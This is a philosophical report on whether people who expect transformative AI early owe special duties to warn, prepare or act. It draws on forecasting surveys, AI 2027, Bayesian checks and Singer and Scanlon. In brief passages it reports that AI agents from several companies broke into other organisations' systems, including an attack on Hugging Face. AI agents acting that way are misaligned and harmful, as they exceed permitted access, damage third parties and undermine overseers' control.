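# Special Obligations of People Who Foresee Transformative AI Before Others

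## Early foresight of AI and the idea of a special obligation

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term is defined by this effect, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by ability and roughly means software that does most intellectual work as well as skilled people do. Some people came to expect transformative AI years before most others, which raises the ethical question of whether foreseeing such a change gives a person duties that others lack.

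In this report, an early foreseer is someone who comes to expect transformative AI well before most others do, whether from public evidence or private information, and who may turn out to be wrong. The idea that knowledge accelerates goes back at least to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. People have only recently begun to attach dates to the result, and some of them rearrange their careers around those dates.

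### How far expectations still differ

The best recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On that scale, credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10.

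The industrial revolution presumably falls between electricity and agriculture on this scale, so a cautious definition of "transformative" would include only Levels 9 and 10. By that definition, the experts gave transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2040, and the superforecasters a little over 31%. Including Level 8 roughly doubles these figures, to about 70% and 65%. The public expected less. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. The public's average is closer to the level of credit cards than to that of electricity.

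The forecasts differ more on when AI will advance than on how large its effects will be. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can do nearly all the useful work in every desk job better than a 90th-percentile professional, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Asked when AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a human expert a full working day, superforecasters answered 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

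Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), members of a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work, an AI company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI and prefer the result. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The group's forecast is more than twenty years earlier than that of the median expert on the panel. The panel answered half a year before the group did, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

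Experts also disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems. The review warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be overrepresented in such surveys, and that framing the same question differently produces substantially different dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and reports that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years and that no group looks especially reliable.

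Opinion polls are limited evidence of foresight, because most of them measure what people want rather than what they expect. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier. But a person can want AI to slow down because of concerns about jobs, for example, without expecting anything on the scale of the industrial revolution.

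In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said more slowly.

The public has sometimes expected advanced AI sooner than specialists, though. In an earlier American survey, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, respondents gave a 54% chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047. It would be odd to credit the American public with foresight on this basis, since many respondents probably gave a number without drawing any conclusion from it. This suggests limiting the early foreseers whose duties are in question to people who hold the expectation firmly enough that it could change what they do.

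### The claim of "situational awareness"

The clearest statement of the predicament is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He wrote that the world would soon wake up to what was coming, but that for the moment "perhaps a few hundred people" understood it, most of them in San Francisco and inside the AI companies. He counted himself among them. He described these people as having "situational awareness", a term already used in AI research, usually for a model's awareness of its own circumstances (Fortune, 2025).

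He stressed that his reasoning was simple. The computing power that companies used to train their best models had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms added a similar gain. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work as an agent. In four years, these trends had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a clever high-school student (GPT-4). He expected a second jump of the same size around 2027, which could produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher and could then speed up the research itself.

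The claim is awkward because anyone could have drawn those lines. Aschenbrenner held that the few hundred had no special gift. They had "trusted the trendlines" while others derided them, and had been proved right. He left open whether they would be right about the following years, and allowed that they might end up as an odd footnote in history. An outsider in 2024 had little basis for judging the claim. Nobody could check the number, Aschenbrenner belonged to the group he praised, and conspiracy stories also typically feature a small group that has seen what everyone else refuses to see. To members of the group, justified foresight and a shared delusion would have felt much the same.

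Forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" within a decade, and described month by month how this might happen. By December, the same forecasters' *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. Three months after that, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November forecast moved the dates earlier still. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's own predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

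Meanwhile, more people came to foresee transformative AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. They asserted only "a real risk" that progress would outrun understanding and control, a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's timetable. Over the following weeks, it emerged that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-September, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described self-improving AI as a once-abstract risk that had reached the centre of public debate. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown.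 In November, Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reported that many people were revising their predicted dates, and also devoted a section to the many sceptics.

Far more than a few hundred people now expect transformative AI, but it is still not the common view. Whether someone is early now depends on exactly what they expect. Hardly anyone who follows the news in late 2026 would be surprised to hear that AI might change a great deal, but a person who expects it to replace AI researchers next year is still either far ahead of most experts or mistaken.

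### Two ways of being early

Some early foreseers have the same evidence as everyone else and read it differently. Others know something that the public does not.

A personal essay posted online in 2026 illustrates the first position. The writer describes feeling alone three times. The first was at age twelve, on learning that a malaria net costs a few dollars, that around $5,000 in donations prevents a death on average, and that kind and decent adults went about their days regardless. The second was in March 2020, when COVID cases were doubling every few days. Extending the straight line on a logarithmic graph implied full hospitals or a lockdown within weeks, but guests at a London wedding were discussing their plans for the spring. The third was in 2026, after investigators published details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The evidence was publicly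 available each time. The writer thinks people respond less to evidence than to one another. When they see nobody else alarmed, they conclude that things are probably fine.

This is a personal account, not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The three cases also differ more than the shared feeling suggests. In the malaria case, people ignored a known fact, and no forecast was involved. The COVID forecast was tested within days. The AI forecast is still unresolved, and people remember the lonely predictions that came true more easily than those that didn't. A reader replied that the writer was probably less alone about AI than in the two earlier cases, and the polls tend to support this.

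The second kind of foreseer has private information, such as an unreleased model's test results or a view of how fast colleagues' work is going. The November forecast illustrates how much this can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They study the question full time, and one fact about the inside of one company moved their forecast by a year or more. Staff who saw the pace pick up could have known about it before the forecasters did.

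The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Aschenbrenner's note on his sources lists public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. But the distinction affects what a person can owe. Someone who has only read the public evidence can show others all of it and still may not persuade them. An insider might persuade them at once, but may have promised not to speak.

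### What makes an obligation special

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines a special obligation as one that a person owes to particular people, such as friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens or anyone to whom they have made a promise. A natural duty, by contrast, is one that everyone owes to everyone, such as helping a person in danger when this requires little sacrifice. The difference lies in what explains the duty. If Anna promised to remind Ben that he has given up alcohol for Lent, she must do so partly because she promised, and she would not owe him the reminder otherwise.

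The entry's other example sits closer to the early foreseer. A woman in a bar knows that someone has poisoned her neighbour's drink. She must warn the neighbour, and since nobody else knows, it looks as though she has a duty that others lack. On the encyclopedia's analysis she does not. Her knowledge and her place at the bar put her in a position to fulfil a duty that everyone has, and anybody else who knew what she knows would have to speak up too. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, draws the boundary the same way: an account of special relationships has to exclude mere causal proximity, the accident of being the one who can help. (Jeske also thinks that nothing much hangs on the choice between "duty" and "obligation", and the two words are interchangeable here.)

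Here the term has a wider sense, meaning a duty that falls only on some people because of their position, knowledge or past acts. It need not favour anyone in particular; an early foreseer's duty, if there is one, might be owed to more or less the whole world. The woman at the bar has a special obligation in this sense because the duty falls on her and nobody else in the room, though in the strict sense she has an ordinary obligation that only she can carry out.

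The source of the duty has practical consequences, whichever label is used. A duty that rests only on what a person knows would seem to lapse once everyone knows it, and on the usual view a natural duty to help requires no great sacrifice. A duty that rests on a promise, a job or a role in building the technology could continue after that and require more sacrifice. The comparison with the bar also makes the foreseer's evidence look stronger than it is. The woman knows about the poison, whereas the foreseer has some graphs and an argument, and the neighbour may have looked at the same graphs without becoming alarmed.

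### Warning, preparing and acting

"Doing something about it" covers duties of quite different weight. Warning means telling others what one expects and why. Preparing means getting ready for the change, or helping others to, by building up savings, skills, laws or institutions that would be useful if it came. Acting here means trying to alter what happens, for example by leaving or joining an AI company, campaigning for a halt, or obstructing a project.

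A person can do one without the others. *AI 2027* gave an alarming forecast but said it was not a recommendation, since its goal was predictive accuracy. By November 2026, several of the people who wrote it were calling for an urgent pause. *Pacing the Frontier* took a position in between, asking for tools that would make it possible to slow down later. It is natural to ask for better grounds for trying to change the course of events than for giving a warning, because a mistaken attempt may leave other people living with the results of a belief they never shared. A mistaken warning can waste people's time and worry them, but they remain free to disagree with it.

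Someone who believes they foresee transformative AI, or who has to judge such a person, needs to settle several questions in order. The first is whether the foresight is real or only a confident opinion that friends share. If it is real, the next question is what makes it a duty, since knowledge alone may not. Any duty should then be tested impartially, by asking whether people would choose such a rule without knowing whether they would be among the foreseers, and how much weight the foreseers' beliefs deserve in a decision that affects people who don't hold them. The next step is to work out what the duty requires, including whom to warn, what to do about confidential knowledge, and whether to do more than warn. The last question is who should keep what an early foreseer gains by being early.

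The answer at any of these steps may be no, but that does not always end the inquiry. A person who foresees transformative AI early and finds no ground for a special obligation still has the natural duties that everyone has, and those duties alone might require them to warn others.

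## Checking whether you know something others do not

People in every generation have felt sure that a great upheaval was coming, and few of them were right. The objection from unequal knowledge starts from this fact. It holds that people who foresee transformative AI early cannot show others that they are right, and that being right would not entitle them to decide for others anyway. Before asking whether foresight gives them any authority, people who feel sure about transformative AI need a way to tell whether they are right.

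### What a conviction is worth by itself

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a rough idea of how much the feeling is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an upheaval is near. A thoughtful person who looks into it becomes convinced 60% of the time if it is near, and 15% of the time if it is not. In a thousand situations like this, the upheaval is near in 100, and the person becomes convinced in 60 of those. It is not near in the other 900, and the person becomes convinced in 135. Of the 195 convinced people, 60 are right, or about 31%:

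P(near | convinced) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

The numbers are made up, and a higher starting chance would give a higher result. Starting from the 35% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to transformative AI by 2040 would count some evidence twice, because that figure already reflects much of the evidence that convinced the person.

The 135 are thoughtful people who looked into the question and got it wrong, and they feel just as the 60 do. Both groups also have arguments, though an outsider who follows a foreseer's arguments can reasonably arrive at a probability well above 31%. A check is useful only if it tends to give different results for the two groups. Four checks are worth making, in this order: what exactly the person predicted, how accurate earlier predictions were, whether anyone has answered the informed people who disagree, and whether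 money, status or friends reward the belief.

### Pinning down the prediction

The claim that "AI will change everything" is too vague to be wrong. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three more specific claims that many people in AI safety now combine: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, which will speed that work up; that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human; and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each claim includes a direction, a speed and a scale, so a person can be right about the direction but wrong by decades about the speed. People can also easily mistake being right about the first claim for being right about all three.

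Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people did something like this in November when they reacted to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. But those findings are about automating AI research, and people who expect slow change usually doubt a later step, from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. That step may depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research would not necessarily speed up. The findings therefore gave people who already doubted that step no new reason to change their minds.

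Even a prediction with a date may be too vague to test. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a claim that events could prove false and put its probability at about 6%, but still gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The title of *AI 2027* has caused confusion about what it predicted. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI has not arrived by January 2028, many people will say that the forecast failed, although the forecasters always thought it quite likely that AGI would take longer.

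### The record of earlier predictions

Some early believers predicted a date for the wrong reasons. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal had nothing to do with recent AI progress, though the date looks impressive now. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control, between 2005 and 2030, as Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence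 explosion?* That period has four years left. Vinge also thought the technical route there was unpredictable and unimportant.

Understanding how AI works matters for someone asking about their duties, because a person who is right about its arrival but wrong about how it works may prepare for the wrong thing or warn people about the wrong thing.

The best numbers on recent forecasts come from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields predicted events related to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. So far 38 of the 172 questions have an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI progress that actually took place:

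| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

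Both the AI experts and the superforecasters expected less AI progress than happened, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off. This is good evidence that someone could have been right about AI in 2022 while excellent forecasters were wrong. It is weaker evidence that AI experts have special insight. In the same tournament, the experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI is the field where that made them more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a simple algorithm that extended the current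 trend beat individual forecasters in both.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. An unsigned comparison, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, credits the earlier scenario with foreseeing the boom in chatbots and the technique of having models reason step by step before answering. A list of correct predictions is weaker evidence than a score covering every prediction, and the scenario also had misses. One concerned AI propaganda. Kokotajlo had remarked that it was less effective than feared, and he explained in a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts that he was referring to the 2021 scenario. Still, few people in 2021 were describing anything like the world of 2026, and he got a good deal of it right.

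The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A July update raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The leading American companies were much closer together than predicted, with a gap of at most two months instead of three to nine. The grade for the forecast of AI's growing ability to do long coding tasks depends on which version is used, because the graph the group originally shared contained an error.

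In the newest check, from November, however, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This is a single quantity, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the scenario has some support from people with no stake in its success. The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the group's models before publication, expected slower progress and found the story far-fetched. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

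Leopold Aschenbrenner was also good on the general trend and worse on particular figures. *How did Leopold do*, an online evaluation from early 2026, names revenue as his clearest miss. He predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the most generous estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* lists his prediction that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 as still open.

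For comparison, the State of AI Report publishes predictions each year for the following twelve months and then grades them in public. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. People who follow AI for a living were right about half the time when predicting only one year ahead.

A good record on questions like these is a reason to listen to a forecaster about the next year or two, but it is little guide to their accuracy about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 was close to zero, so the best short-term forecasters included both worried and unworried people. A record of early foresight doesn't always go with expecting rapid AI progress, either. Ramez Naam predicted the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people did, and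 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he argues that runaway AI progress is not imminent.

### Informed people who disagree

Philosophers disagree about what to do when someone equally clever and well informed reaches a different conclusion from yours. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out the shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become less confident, and that neither has a reason to favour their own answer just because it is theirs. Adam Elga generalised this into the view that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Thomas Kelly objected that the evidence still counts, so the friend who did the sum correctly has more reason to stick with their answer than the friend who made a mistake.

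Who counts as a peer matters a great deal. An employee who has watched an unreleased model work has evidence that outside sceptics lack, unlike the friends at the restaurant, who have both seen the bill. Someone who has read only the public evidence does not have this advantage, and cannot refuse to count sceptics as peers merely because they are sceptical. The reason for excluding them must be one that person would have accepted before the disagreement came up.

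Disagreement of this kind can also be very hard to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would move their beliefs the most. This exercise is also useful for someone who foresees transformative AI alone, who should be able to name something that could happen in the next few years and would change their mind.

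Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out the most developed sceptical position, which people often misread. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept that AI could transform society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They also expect its effects to arrive slowly, because inventing a technology is much quicker than getting hospitals, courts and factories to reorganise around it. If they are right, a person may foresee transformative AI correctly and still have no emergency to warn anyone about. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that people who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Presumably, the same is true of people who abandon the view because a newer model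 impresses them.

Other sceptical claims have become harder to defend. In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that AI helped much with building AI, and a METR experiment had found that open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. By November 2026, METR was attributing perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem refuted the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read. It is also now hard to maintain that only charlatans believe in superintelligence, since, as Williams points out, the believers include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. Sceptics can still reasonably argue that new technology spreads slowly through society, and that automating AI research falls short of outdoing experts at everything.

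A more general complaint is that nobody should do ethics about the future, because the predictions will be wrong and making them helps companies advertise. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) concedes much of this. Lazar accuses much writing on existential risk of determinism, meaning that it infers the outcome from the technology and ignores the society that will use it. He proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Ethicists would ask which dangers and opportunities would arise if AI gained some ability that plausibly extends what it can do now, and then look for places to intervene, without predicting what will happen.

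Lazar thinks this approach is especially suitable where progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and somebody can influence them. His example is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would treat minorities unfairly. The harm so far has been smaller than their work suggested it might be, and Lazar gives their warnings much of the credit. This makes it harder to judge people's past predictions, since a warning that people act on can make the person who gave it look wrong.

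Lazar also places transformative AI inside the horizon, though with less confidence. He argues that it will probably resemble current systems in design, that the same companies will probably build it, and that the world around it will be broadly familiar. Those were reasonable assumptions in April 2025. But if AI begins to redesign itself as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, the assumption about design gets weaker, and the people who expect transformative AI soonest may be able to say the least about what follows. Lazar's reply is therefore a better defense of people who make modest predictions than of people who make dramatic ones.

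People who believe they foresee transformative AI can try to answer objections to their view, even if some go unanswered. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) goes through critical comments on Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 one at a time. Patel had spent much of the previous eighteen months arguing publicly that models were held back by their inability to learn as people do, and someone who has argued the other side is less likely to have overlooked it.

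### Who rewards the belief

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has drawn attention to the appeal of believing that one lives at a turning point. The belief makes ordinary work feel momentous and lets believers see themselves as among the few who understand. Will Douglas Heaven went further in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025, comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in which believers expect salvation or doom and postpone the date whenever it gets too close.

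The comparison fits some believers, and one test is how their predicted dates move. A prophet's date moves later each time it fails. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's group expected superintelligence around 2034, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but by November the group thought it might well come before 2028. They gave reasons both times and published their grades, which conspiracy theorists rarely do. Still, swings that large are embarrassing because they show how loosely the evidence constrains the forecast. Some of the evidence is also now hidden. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the central finding largely on trust.

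Money also makes it harder to judge whether you know something others do not. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which would probably interest investors as well as alarm other people. Sceptics can also benefit from their views. Narayanan and Kapoor call their essay the most influential thing either had ever done, and are turning it into a book. Temperament affects people's views too. Fisher and Severini recount that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

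A reward for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false, but it raises the chance that a person would be convinced even if it were. Suppose that salaries and friendships raise the chance of conviction in the example from 60% to 70% if the belief is true, and from 15% to 40% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the person's conviction then supports a probability of only about 16%.

Agreement among friends is weaker evidence than it seems, for a similar reason. If a second thoughtful person reaches the same conviction independently, the probability rises from 31% to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. But if the other two read the same report and talk to the first, they might each come to share the first person's conviction 95% of the time when the upheaval is near and 90% of the time when it is not. In that case, the agreement of all three raises the probability only to about 33%, from 31% with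 the first person alone.

The reaction to METR's report comes uncomfortably close to this. The day after it appeared, Cotra (2026) used it to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, those two published their own forecast, whose biggest source was the same report. Cotra also works at METR, but did not work on that project and had not seen the unredacted version. A reader who came across both posts might have counted two or three separate alarms when there was mostly one. People in a circle like this do not always agree, however. Redwood Research had also thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in its post giving Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's worries, gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than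 a 50% chance and thought that some people were overreacting.

### Judging a warner whom others ignore

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy tried to turn this kind of judgement into a method in *Warnings* (2017), which studies people who correctly predicted disasters but whom the authorities ignored. Harry Markopolos, for instance, reported Bernard Madoff's fraud to regulators for years, and Ivor van Heerden warned before Katrina that a hurricane could flood New Orleans.

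Clarke and Eddy drew up a list of criteria from such cases, under four headings. They ask whether the disaster would be the first of its kind, which makes people slow to believe in it, and whether the warning sounds outlandish. They ask whether responsibility is so spread out among the people who would have to act that nobody takes it. The warner should be a proven expert who reasons from data, and is often anxious and hard to get along with. The critics may have careers invested in the old view, or may reject the warning without knowing the subject. Clarke and Eddy then applied the criteria to people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s.

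The criteria explain well why people ignore true warnings, but they are much worse at identifying which warnings are true, because in nearly all the cases behind them the warner turned out to be right. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing both how often true warners are data-driven, anxious experts whom officials brush aside and how often mistaken warners are. The book provides only the first rate, and there is no matching study of anxious experts with data who warned of disasters that never came. The criteria also do not establish when the event will happen, so someone who warns thirty years early may score just as well as someone who warns two years early.

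### How much confidence a duty needs

Any duty should depend on the confidence a person is entitled to, which may be far below the confidence they feel. The level required varies with the act. If the burden on the person acting is a tenth of the harm the act would spare others if the danger is real, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify it. A 31% chance is therefore enough to justify telling friends and colleagues what one expects, with the odds attached, or learning something that would be useful either way. It is a poor basis for an act that places serious burdens on people who do not share the belief, and false alarms also do harm.

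A foreseer at 31% plausibly has a duty to do the checks first. They take little effort compared with what is at stake, and a person who suspects that they know something terrible can hardly excuse their silence by saying that they never looked into it. As the prediction proves specific, scores well and holds up against people who have no reason to agree, the person can owe more effort and sacrifice. A person who does the checks and comes out at 5% owes correspondingly less, and should probably tell the friends they alarmed that their estimate has dropped.

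Even a justified forecast can move by years within a few months, so a duty based on one should allow for the date being wrong. Mowshowitz holds that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time beyond 2027, and also bad if it fails when nothing decisive happens by then. Someone who empties a pension or abandons a degree because of one November forecast meets the first condition but not the second.

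## Finding what would ground the obligation

Suppose a pharmacist who has read the public evidence carefully and an engineer who trains models at an AI company have both done the checks and still take transformative AI seriously. Their shared belief does not imply that they have the same duties. Whether they do depends on the ground of each duty, meaning the fact that explains why that particular person has it.

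Philosophers who write about global poverty and climate change have drawn up lists of grounds for obligations. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) mentions several facts that can single someone out, including having contributed to a bad situation, having benefited from it and having the capacity to help. David Miller lists six grounds, which Dzah's thesis gives as causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit. Miller wants such a list because he thinks it intolerable to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so, as Brooks quotes him, we must hold somebody responsible. He has in mind suffering that already exists, but the disaster that someone foresees may never come. His list also leaves out knowledge. Anyone who thinks that foresight creates duties has to show either that it does so through one of these grounds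 or that it is a ground by itself.

### Being able to help

The simplest argument starts from what a foreseer could do for other people:

1. If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, they ought to do it.
2. The arrival of transformative AI could be very bad for people who have not prepared for it.
3. Early foreseers can make it less bad by telling others what to expect, and they give up little by doing so.
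4. Early foreseers therefore ought to tell others.

The first premise comes from Peter Singer's essay on the refugees of East Bengal, *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972). Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference how far away the person in need is, or how many others could help but don't. He prefers a stronger version, in which people must help unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

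Singer could take knowledge for granted, since nobody in 1971 could claim to be unaware of Bengal, so his principle applied to all well-off people. When only some people know of a danger, the same principle requires more of them. Singer also points out that people who give after many others are in a different position, because less is still needed. Similarly, someone who warned about AI in 2015 could add more than someone who repeats the warning now that over a thousand AI company employees have signed one.

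The third premise is the weak one. Wading into the pond saves the child, but telling people about AI helps them only if the forecast is right, they believe it and they can do something useful about it. If the pharmacist writes a blog post, probably few people will read it and fewer will believe it, but she might do some good by talking to her sister, who is about to borrow heavily for a degree in translation.

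The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses a case very like that conversation. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. He derives a Rescue Principle close to Singer's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes: it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would be enough. He also proposes a Principle of Helpfulness. In his example, a person has information that would save somebody else a great deal of time and effort on their life's project, though they don't desperately need it. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to withhold it out of indifference.

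The Principle of Helpfulness does not depend on AI being dangerous. The sister can use the forecast whether AI turns out well or badly, so someone who expects mostly good outcomes has the same reason to share it as someone who expects harm.

Liao (2002), reviewing Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, denies that helpfulness of this kind is a duty. A very rich person could buy a yacht for someone who dreams of sailing round the world and hardly notice the expense. Liao thinks this would be generous but not obligatory, because we owe people help with what any good life needs, such as food and education, but not with whatever their own plans require. The comparison is a little unfair to Scanlon, since a person who shares information still has it afterwards. A warning about losing one's livelihood is also more like help with getting food than the gift of a yacht. But the pharmacist has only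 a forecast, and if it is wrong, the sister may give up a career for nothing. The pharmacist therefore also owes her an estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right, and the best reasons for doubting that estimate.

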